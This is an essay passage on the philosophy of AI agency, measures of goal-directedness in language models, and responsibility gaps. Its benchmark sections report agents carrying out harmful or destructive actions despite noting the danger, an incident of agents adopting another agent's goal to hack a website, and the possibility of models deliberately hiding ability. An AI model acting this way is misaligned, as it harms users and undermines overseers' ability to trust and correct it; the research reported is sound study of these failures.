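Self-maintenance explains why sugar is worth pursuing for a bacterium, but it explains human goals much less well. A hunger striker acts on a goal that directly threatens survival. Jaeger treats self-sacrifice as an exception that usually benefits an organism's relatives, but a hunger strike may benefit only strangers. The claim that only a being that maintains itself can acquire such goals would need a separate argument, because the goal itself has nothing to do with staying alive.

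### Missing self-direction

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) distinguishes basic agency from autonomous agency. Basic agency is the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and a bacterium swimming toward food has it. An autonomous agent also sets its own goals, chooses among worthwhile options, and can examine and revise its values. In an example the paper borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man stuck in a pit isn't directing his own life, because he can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

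Formosa and colleagues hold that current AI systems have neither kind of agency, because the systems work within "pre-programmed objectives". They compare these systems to people who grew up under oppression, since training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise.

The case against autonomous agency is much stronger than the case against basic agency. A bacterium doesn't choose its goals or revise its values either, so the absence of self-chosen goals can't show that AI systems lack the basic agency bacteria have. The comparison with oppression has a similar problem, because someone who grew up under oppression may lack autonomy in this demanding sense but still cooks, travels and argues on purpose.

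Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, offer a stricter account, which bacteria satisfy and language models don't. They require an agent to meet three conditions:

- **Individuality:** it produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** its goals or standards arise from what it needs to keep itself going. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, but a language model doesn't fall apart if it answers badly.
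- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A hospital patient may benefit from what a nurse does, but the patient isn't the one acting.

They don't restrict self-maintenance to metabolism. A person's habits can also sustain one another, as when someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to write a good paper and so remains a philosopher. This explains human goals better than survival alone could.

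On the third condition, Barandiaran and Almendros concede that a language model with added memory, planning and tools can write instructions that guide its own later steps, whereas a bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt. They compare the model with these additions to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. They still deny that such a system is an agent, because it doesn't sustain itself or generate its own norms.

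Popa's minimal agency and these three conditions come from the same 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Popa relies on its general description of a system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm, while Barandiaran and Almendros rely on its more detailed account of what that involves. Part of the disagreement over AI agency is therefore about how much biology to read into "by itself".

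### Are the objectives pre-programmed?

The phrase "pre-programmed objectives" fits a language-model agent less well than a traditional chess program, whose programmers write down what counts as winning. Engineers choose a training objective for the model, such as predicting the next word or earning high ratings, but training produces the policy, and nobody can simply read the policy's goals from the model's weights. After deployment, the user supplies the task and the agent chooses many of the steps. An agent asked to fix a bug may write a test, discover that a piece of supporting software is out of date, and start replacing it, even though nobody programmed these subgoals in advance.

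Jaeger recognises that developers now specify objectives indirectly, but argues that a language model still has a fixed task, even if that task is as general as completing phrases. This description leaves out almost everything of interest about an agent, since it applies equally to an agent booking a holiday and one deleting a database.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each without giving them a task. He told them they could do what they wanted and gave them a memory that lasted through ten cycles of activity. In seven of the 18 runs the model took on a project, in four it experimented on its own behaviour, and in seven it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature. In one run, OpenAI's o3 chose to study ant colonies. It devised a search algorithm that marks bad routes with "negative pheromones", wrote a program to test it, and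 found four bugs by working through the program step by step.

No one had asked o3 to study ants or look for bugs. This is some evidence against Barandiaran and Almendros' claim that language models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them, although Szeider's software prompted the model to reflect and plan between cycles. A sceptic could also point out that the instructions described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so choosing was an assigned task.

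Training probably also had a strong influence on the choices. Every run of o3 and GPT-5 produced projects, and every run of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect training data and the models' design, not genuine self-awareness. But people's interests also reflect their upbringing, and a friend's choice of hobby can be predictable and still be their own. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) finds that models and people select different goals when they are free to choose. An unusual goal can still guide action, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that talks like a person also chooses goals like one.

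The evidence on self-monitoring favours the sceptics more. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send emails, run commands and manage files by themselves, but they didn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. An agent that can't judge its own limits lacks part of what Formosa and colleagues require for autonomy, though it may still pursue goals.

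### A condition on how systems process information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems may behave alike but work very differently inside. The first point is mainly a reason to test a system in other circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, while the second is a better reason to look inside it.

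They divide systems into three classes according to how an output R depends on an input I. In each case, ε is random error.

- **Class I** systems react without memory: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The multiplier α may change over time, but not because of the input.
- **Class II** systems can have memory, but transform information by a fixed rule T: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself in light of their own outputs: R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + ε(t), and T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t)), where G says how the rule changes.

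In Classes II and III, the transformation must also be impossible to reverse from the output alone. For example, an average of 10 could come from readings of 10 and 10 or 5 and 15.

Suppose three simple devices each receive a reading of 0 and then five readings of 10.

| Class | What the device does | Its five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| I | Doubles the current reading | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| II | Doubles the average of the current and previous readings | 10, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
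| III | Does the same at first, but cuts its multiplier by a tenth after any output above 15 | 10, 20, 18, 16.2, 14.6 |

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents. This rules out resistors, decision trees and simple thermostats, even if it is useful to describe them as wanting something. Belonging to Class III isn't sufficient for agency. The third device in the table, for example, adapts but has no obvious goal.

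They illustrated the classes by simulating a switch, a memristor and an adaptive memristor. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier. They applied a regular wave to each device and plotted its output against its input. The switch responded immediately at one of two fixed strengths. The memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which indicates memory. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted because the device was adjusting its own sensitivity.

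The boundary between Classes II and III depends partly on what an observer counts as memory. Like Floridi and Sanders' program that learns tic-tac-toe, the third device in the table follows one fixed rule if an observer counts its adjustable multiplier as part of its memory. It then belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues similarly treat the ordinary memristor's changing resistance as memory, not as a change of rule. This dependence on the observer is a serious difficulty for them, because they want agency to be an objective feature of a system and reject the view that it depends on an observer's frame of reference.

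The boundary between Classes I and II is also unclear. The simulated switch changes on a timer, regardless of its input, whereas a real thermostat responds to temperature. Class I requires that the input can be recovered from the output, but many temperatures produce the same "on" signal. A simple thermostat fails the proposed condition, though, whichever of the two classes it belongs in.

### Do language-model agents meet the condition?

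A deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed, which suggests that it belongs to Class II, with the text it has read serving as memory. But *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that text in the prompt can have the same effect on a model's output as a change in its weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes a signal through an attention layer, which takes account of the surrounding text, and then multiplies the result by weights. In a version with one number at each stage, suppose the attention layer outputs 2 without some piece of text and 4 with it, and the weight is 3. With the text, the result is 3 × 4 = 12. Without it, a weight of 6 gives the same result, 6 × 2 = 12, so adding the text is equivalent to doubling the weight. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti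 and Achour, 2025) extends the proof to more realistic transformers.

Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never makes this change to the weights. The equivalent change also depends on which word the model is processing, and it disappears when the text is removed. Someone who requires a lasting physical change could therefore keep the model in Class II.

But Kagan and colleagues count recurrent neural networks, which feed information from earlier steps back into later ones, as Class III. Such a network can also run with fixed weights. A language-model agent's outputs become part of the text it reads next, so they affect how it handles later inputs. It would be hard to justify including the recurrent network but not the agent. The condition gives a good reason to doubt that simple devices are agents, but not a clear reason to deny that language-model agents are.

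### Does talk of agency protect companies?

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) adds the political objection that describing an AI system as "acting" or "deciding" diverts attention from the organisation using it. Organisations build or buy these systems for their own purposes and modify them when they don't serve those purposes. Rehak also points out that people say AI takes jobs, although managers decide whether to cut them. Air Canada's attempt to treat its chatbot as responsible for its own actions is a clear example of the diversion Rehak describes.

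This is a good reason to name the organisation whenever it made the decision, but it isn't evidence about whether the system pursues goals. Employees are agents, and their employer can still be liable for what they do. Legislators can also stop companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Calling the system a tool doesn't guarantee that the company will take responsibility either, since a manufacturer can blame a customer for misusing a tool. Barandiaran and Almendros, who also deny that language models are agents, warn that dismissing the models as mere statistical processors can lead people to overlook what they can do and the risks they pose. Rehak's examples can't settle the empirical question of whether talk of agency makes people blame companies less.

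### Which objections depend on experience?

Proof that a coding agent had experiences would not affect Popa's argument, because people would still have set the agent's main goals. It would not affect Jaeger's argument either, because the agent would still not manufacture itself. It also wouldn't change whether the agent meets the condition that Kagan and colleagues propose, which concerns only inputs, internal states and outputs.

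The proof might matter more to Formosa and colleagues, who say that basic agency doesn't require consciousness but that revising one's values requires some self-consciousness. Barandiaran and Almendros's three conditions for agency don't require experience, although they say that a language model lacks any concern for or awareness of achieving its goals, which sounds like a claim about experience. They regard a bacterium as a clear example of an agent without discussing whether it feels anything.

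Rehak's argument depends on experience most directly, because his definition of agency includes a moment of conscious decision. If "conscious" refers to experience, a system that feels nothing can't be an agent, whatever it does. His definition also includes responsibility. Many philosophers think that moral responsibility requires consciousness, but this requirement is awkward even for conscious creatures, because a dog that digs up a bone would not be an agent unless it were also responsible for what it did.

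## Whether goal-directedness can be measured, and what tests have found

Most objections to AI agency don't depend on experience, so evidence about how AI systems behave and how they work inside can help settle them. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence from language models, but they disagree about what it measures. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

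They support this with several small examples, most of which concern maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer predicts a system by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In one example, a mouse may be looking for cheese, but there is none. Every way of moving then does equally well, so a mouse that wanders at random pursues cheese as well as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it would count any agent as directed toward anything it cannot influence.

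The published definition doesn't have this result, because MEG is always zero for an outcome that the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote that MacDermott and colleagues prove this, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get here, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed toward the cheese. They are equal only because, by this measure, none of them is goal-directed toward the cheese at all.

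The example shows that a score of zero is ambiguous. A mouse that searches every corner for missing cheese gets zero, and so does a mouse with no interest in cheese. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to put some cheese in the grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that replacing the mouse with a stone causes no difficulty either. The stone has only one option, so a random guess predicts its behaviour perfectly, and attributing a goal to it cannot improve the prediction.

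Rajcic and Søgaard think a third case is less clear, in which a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They say the verdict depends on how one formalises the situation, because different moves might lead to different states with the same utility. But if the utilities are the same, the score is again zero, however many states the mouse passes through. The score can rise above zero only if the observer chooses another utility function, such as one that rewards falling in sooner, and the mouse can affect how soon it falls in. MEG's answer isn't wrong in any of the three cases, though the black hole shows how much that answer depends on the outcome the observer asks about.

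### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger objection is that it is hard to say in general how an observer could distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

Experiments can sometimes distinguish between goals that would explain the same behavior. Suppose a corridor has cheddar at one end and nothing at the other, and a mouse always runs to the cheddar. The mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69 both for wanting cheddar and for wanting cheese of any kind. If the experimenter then puts brie at the empty end and the mouse still always chooses the cheddar, its score for cheddar stays at 0.69, but its score for cheese of any kind falls to zero because both ends now offer cheese. An observer who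 recorded only whether the mouse got cheese would miss its preference for cheddar.

However, there is always a more specific description left to test, such as cheddar of a certain brand. The objection therefore shows that a high score doesn't identify a system's exact goal. It doesn't show that two observers who test the same goal in the same environment will get different scores. Most scientific claims also leave more specific cases untested. For example, a trial that finds aspirin relieves headaches hasn't tested every brand at every hour of the day.

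A system's goals are also hard to infer from its behaviour because the behaviour depends on what the system believes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. Someone who saw only the delivery could suppose that the drone's goal was to reach the customer and its map was wrong, or that its map was right and its goal was to put pizza on the highway. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't determine both a system's goal and its model of the world, because many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour. This is a good reason to look inside the system as well.

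### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can smell the same cheese. Each observes the other's decision, and they decide at the same time. A causal graph of this case would have an arrow from each mouse's decision to the other's. The two arrows would form a loop, which the kind of causal graph MEG uses doesn't allow.

This loop comes from how the case is described. If the mice move at the same moment, neither can see the other's current move. If they see only each other's earlier moves, every arrow runs forward in time, so there is no loop. But the mice can still depend on each other strategically. When one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and a bluffing mouse has to anticipate this.

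An observer could still score one mouse by holding the other's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. This works less well if the other mouse learns, because computing MEG involves trying out different policies for the first mouse, and the second would respond to each of them. Rajcic and Søgaard consider several ways to model such responses and find that the calculations quickly become impractical, in one case growing exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Their objection identifies a practical limit on measuring agents that adapt to one another, but as they say themselves, the lack of a measurement isn't evidence that these agents have no goals.

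### Does dependence on a frame make a measure arbitrary?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that an observer must make a choice before applying any part of the 2009 account of agency by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The observer has to choose where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables could show that the system is the source of its actions, what makes the pursuit of a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Abel and colleagues call these four choices together a reference frame.

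For the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An engineer could similarly treat a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers. For goals, they point out that even a rock can be described as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a known result that a reward function giving every outcome the same reward is consistent with any behaviour.

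A quantity can depend on a reference frame without being arbitrary, even though Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone can convert one into the other. Reference frames for agency don't yet have conversion rules, so two auditors who used different frames might have no way to reconcile their results. Abel and colleagues present their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

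Two frames can also conflict without being equally good. MEG gives a score of zero to the goal of valuing every outcome equally, because assuming this goal doesn't help to predict anything. It also gives zero to the rock, which has no alternatives. The principle that a goal must improve predictions excludes both examples. Abel and colleagues would say that this principle is itself part of a frame, which is true, but people can defend it by pointing to the predictions it makes possible. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible way to choose between frames and leave the question open.

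An auditor can limit the effect of the frame by choosing it before the test and then repeating the test with other reasonable frames. If a trading agent gets a high score for pursuing profit whether the auditor records its profits hourly or daily, the choice of interval hardly matters. If the result changes with the frame, the auditor should report that too.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that MEG, by definition, measures fit. But how well a model fits a system is also a fact about the system. Similarly, everyone who uses the same method to count the bits needed to describe Dennett's noisy pictures will get the same number.

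### How fully models use their capabilities

A system may do badly on a task because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness in a way that separates the two:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

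A score of 1 means the model uses its capabilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had misjudged its capabilities.

This measure can differ sharply from MEG. Suppose a mouse has such a poor sense of smell that it can find the side with the cheese at most 80% of the time, and it achieves that rate. MEG gives it 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, because its behaviour is only weak evidence that it wants cheese. GD gives it 1, because the mouse does as well as it can.

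Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a measure of this kind might handle the stone and the black hole better. GD is undefined in both cases, and in the case of the missing cheese, because actual, random and best possible performance are all equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. This is arguably a better result than MEG's zero, because it makes clear that the task provides no evidence about the goal.

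Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%. In another, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version of that task, 20% of the model's actions were changed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined measuring and building.

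Everitt and colleagues first measured a model's capabilities by testing it on each part of the task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

For example, with four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the tallest pair 17 cm. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm. It beats a random choice by 1.2 cm when it could have beaten it by 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67.

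No model clearly used its full capabilities on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the results can't rule out that they did. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

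The scores also differed from performance. No model built the two equal towers perfectly under disruption, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built about as well as their results on separate tests predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the larger task, so their scores were lower. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across all four tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a stable feature of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed well below its capabilities.

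The shortfall could arise because models perform worse in long conversations. To check this, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the parts of the task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length can't fully explain the shortfall.

The method assumes that models make a full effort on the short tasks. If a model doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its capabilities and its score will be too high, so a model that deliberately hid its ability could look fully goal-directed. The measure also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model that measures each block once may instead be pursuing a goal its developers trained into it, such as finishing quickly or keeping its answers short. The best models of early 2025 already scored close to 1, so these tasks would probably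 reveal little about today's models.

### Goals inside the model

Another approach is to look for goals in a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera made an early attempt in 2024. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it had learned from a sparse or a dense objective, and they took sparseness as a sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier might detect traces of how a model was trained without detecting any goal.

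Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside networks, because different networks can do the same thing in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. Another classifier, trained to identify a network's task from its weights, did no better than chance. This shows that the weights of separately trained networks are hard to compare. It is weaker evidence about activations within a single model, and sorting data points into two classes hardly counts as pursuing a goal.

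In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues examined the behaviour and activations of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved one square at a time through mazes ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and could see the whole maze as text. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always heading right.

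Some mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few non-optimal moves in these mazes, but 75% of them were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A test based only on the assigned goal would have recorded these detours as random errors.

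They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict information from activations, to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze. The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even in the largest mazes.

These reconstructed maps help with the problem of Levine's drone because they suggest what the model believed when it made a mistake. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

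The figure may partly reflect chance. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a move that is wrong in the real maze will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map. Comparing the moves with maps from unrelated mazes would show how often this happens. Overall, 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% were optimal on the reconstructed maps, so the real maze predicted its moves better. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap partly to having to choose a single square each for the model and the goal when the probes' estimates were imprecise.

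Before the model reasoned about its next move, a probe of its activations could predict that move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy rose to 66.5%, while the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%. The model seemed to replace a general picture of the maze with a decision about what to do next.

None of this shows that the model used the map to choose its moves. As Levine points out, a probe may detect something that is only correlated with what the network uses, and researchers have to intervene on the network to find out. Arghal and colleagues did this by replacing some activations with those the model had produced for a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves did not change when they replaced activations in a single layer at the points where the probes had found the map. Its moves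 changed only when they replaced activations in every layer, either where the model read the maze or just before it chose a move. Replacing everything the model computed from the maze is close to showing it a different maze, so this is little evidence of a separate internal state that represents the goal.

### Pursuing a task blindly

Strong goal pursuit isn't always desirable. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They looked for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark has 90 tasks, 30 of each of three kinds:

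- **Harmful context:** the instruction seems harmless until the agent sees what it involves. For example, a user asks it to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
- **Ambiguity:** the agent has to guess something important. A user asks it to run the script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts and one deletes everything.
- **Contradictory or impossible goals:** a user asks it to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, or to reserve 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk.

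Researchers ran nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and used another language model to judge whether the agent in each run showed blind goal-directedness and whether it fully carried out the undesired action.

| Kind of task | Showed blind goal-directedness | Carried out the undesired action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguity | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | 87.4% | 28.9% |
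| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Rates of blind goal-directedness ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Some small models looked safer than they were. Llama-3.2-11B showed blind goal-directedness in 88.8% of tasks but carried out the undesired action in only 17.7%, mostly because it lacked the skill to finish. The judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs, but all of these runs came from GPT-4.1.

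Shayegani and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour and refined them with trial runs until they did so reliably, so the 80.8% average isn't an estimate of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The rate fell sharply when the researchers told the models to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed, from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1.

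These agents failed because they didn't judge their goals to be impossible or not worth pursuing, not because they pursued them weakly. None of the measures of goal-directedness require that judgement. Some agents that couldn't create the 20,000 GB partition through the ordinary menus tried powerful system commands, and sometimes damaged the virtual computer so badly that it could no longer start. An agent with little goal-directedness would have given up. An agent that reliably opened every file to everyone would get a high MEG score for doing so, but the user wanted the files protected, so the result also depends on which description of the goal the observer chooses.

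Agents sometimes noticed the danger and went ahead anyway. In one run, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then used the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the huge partition was unsafe and unrealistic but decided to continue because the user had asked for it. In Dung's terms, these agents could state a reason against an action without that reason guiding what they did.

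In both this study and the one by Everitt and colleagues, the models often skipped gathering information and went straight to completing the task. One model measured each block once and started building, and others guessed which script to run from its name without reading it. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they first seem to, even though Everitt and colleagues' models made too little effort.

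A fairer test of judgement would also include tasks that the agent should complete, since an agent that refused everything would never count as blindly goal-directed. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) takes tasks that agents have completed and removes the tools that every successful run used. Each impossible task therefore has a possible counterpart, and a good agent should finish the original task but stop when the tools are missing. Some of the altered tasks may still be possible, though, in a way that no run found.

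### Long deployments and groups of agents

All these tests are short. Shayegani and colleagues stopped each run after 15 steps, and Everitt and colleagues usually after about 100. But Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems were succeeding about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. An agent that keeps to its goal for 15 steps could still lose track of it over a week.

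*OS-Marathon* (2026) tests longer, repetitive office work, such as processing a series of insurance claims. Agents that handled individual items correctly still failed to finish the series, and their success fell sharply as each item required consulting more applications. This resembles what Everitt and colleagues found with blocks. But these results don't show whether the agents stopped using abilities they had or lacked the separate ability to keep track of a long job.

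The tests also examine one agent at a time. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, which came from another AI agent, not a human. Testing one of these agents alone might show that it pursued whatever goal it received, but it wouldn't show how the goal spread or whether any agent would question it. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying groups of agents in realistic simulations, though they concede that people may come to use agents in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

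### Do behavioural and internal measures track the same thing?

Arghal and colleagues found that behaviour and activations were broadly consistent, but they studied only one model and did not successfully intervene on its internal map. A more decisive experiment would be to predict how changing a model's apparent internal goal will affect its behaviour, and then make the change.

Suppose a model is heading for square A, and a probe identifies a pattern of activations that represents A as the goal. The researcher replaces only this pattern with the one for square B, leaving the text of the maze unchanged. If the pattern guides the model, the model should now head for B by a sensible route, even in mazes the probe wasn't trained on. Its MEG score for reaching A should fall and its score for reaching B should rise. It should also do as well as before on separate tests of reading mazes and planning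 routes, because a model that had become worse at these tasks would also get a lower score for A. As a control, the researcher could make an equally large change to an unrelated pattern, which should not send the model to B.

Conversely, if new instructions make the model pursue A less strongly, the pattern for A should weaken or have less effect on the model's moves. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with other kinds of task and other models.

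If all these predictions held, it would be hard to argue that the behavioural score and the probe measured different things, or that the goal existed only in the observer's description. If instead two models with the same behavioural score needed completely different interventions, a high score would identify a kind of behaviour that can have several causes, as Rajcic and Søgaard expect. A company would then have to examine each new model to find out what sustained its goals.

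## Whether a system that feels nothing can be responsible

Knowing what goals an AI system pursues doesn't settle who deserves blame when it causes harm. Suppose a learning system does something harmful that its makers and users neither intended nor could have foreseen. It seems unfair to blame them, but odd to blame the system. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some of them think that nothing without experiences could deserve blame, so for them it matters whether the system has experiences, a question most theories of agency leave open.

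### Losing control of a learning machine

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

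This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a robot pet that tries out ways of walking and discovers that galloping saves its battery. It gallops into a small child and injures him. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer couldn't predict what it would learn in their apartment. The designers can't remove all its errors, because it learns by making them. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such behaviour to be responsible for it.

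He accepts that some harms have no culprit. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. He worries that more and more of what machines do will fall outside anyone's control. He also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers, but he treats this as a separate issue. That issue matters a great deal, because a company can foresee that a robot pet may hurt some child without foreseeing how.

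The weights of most language-model agents don't change after release, but their makers still can't predict everything the agents will do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to these agents on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control. But complete control is too high a standard. An employer doesn't completely control its drivers, but may still be to blame for sending out a driver who is drunk. An agent with no identifiable owner is a harder case. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that people have come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, and that keeps running after its owner has gone.

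### Punishing a machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they are surrendering and has not malfunctioned. It attacks for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the war crime.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices are theirs. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the weapon out, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But Sparrow thinks punishing the officer becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets, which a shell doesn't do.

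That leaves the machine. Sparrow's argument against holding it responsible has four steps:

1. Anyone who is morally responsible is a fitting target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
2. It must therefore be at least conceivable to punish them.
3. Treatment counts as punishment only if the wrongdoer suffers as a result.
4. No machine in the foreseeable future will be able to suffer.

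Sparrow grants that a machine might have states that function like desires, and that people could dock its wages, restrain it or destroy it. But he thinks these acts would be punishment only if the machine's suffering mattered morally, so that people would owe it something if they later found it was innocent. He concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

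Responsibility may not require the capacity to suffer. Suppose a brain injury left a man unable to feel distress, and he then carefully planned and committed a murder. No punishment could make him suffer, but most people would still blame him. Sparrow could reply that the man has other experiences and remembers what suffering was like. The case would then show that responsibility doesn't require the capacity to suffer, but would leave open whether it requires experience.

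Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also counts against the link between feeling and responsibility. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders don't control, but Sparrow thinks they aren't responsible because they don't grasp the full moral significance of what they do. Children can suffer, so they are excused by their lack of understanding. A machine might also lack understanding, for reasons unrelated to feeling.

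### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher distinguishes who will pay for harm from who deserves to suffer for it. If a robot injures someone and nobody has a legal duty to pay, legislators can make someone pay regardless of fault or set up an insurance fund. But people also want retribution. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even at a cost to themselves, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the culprit is.

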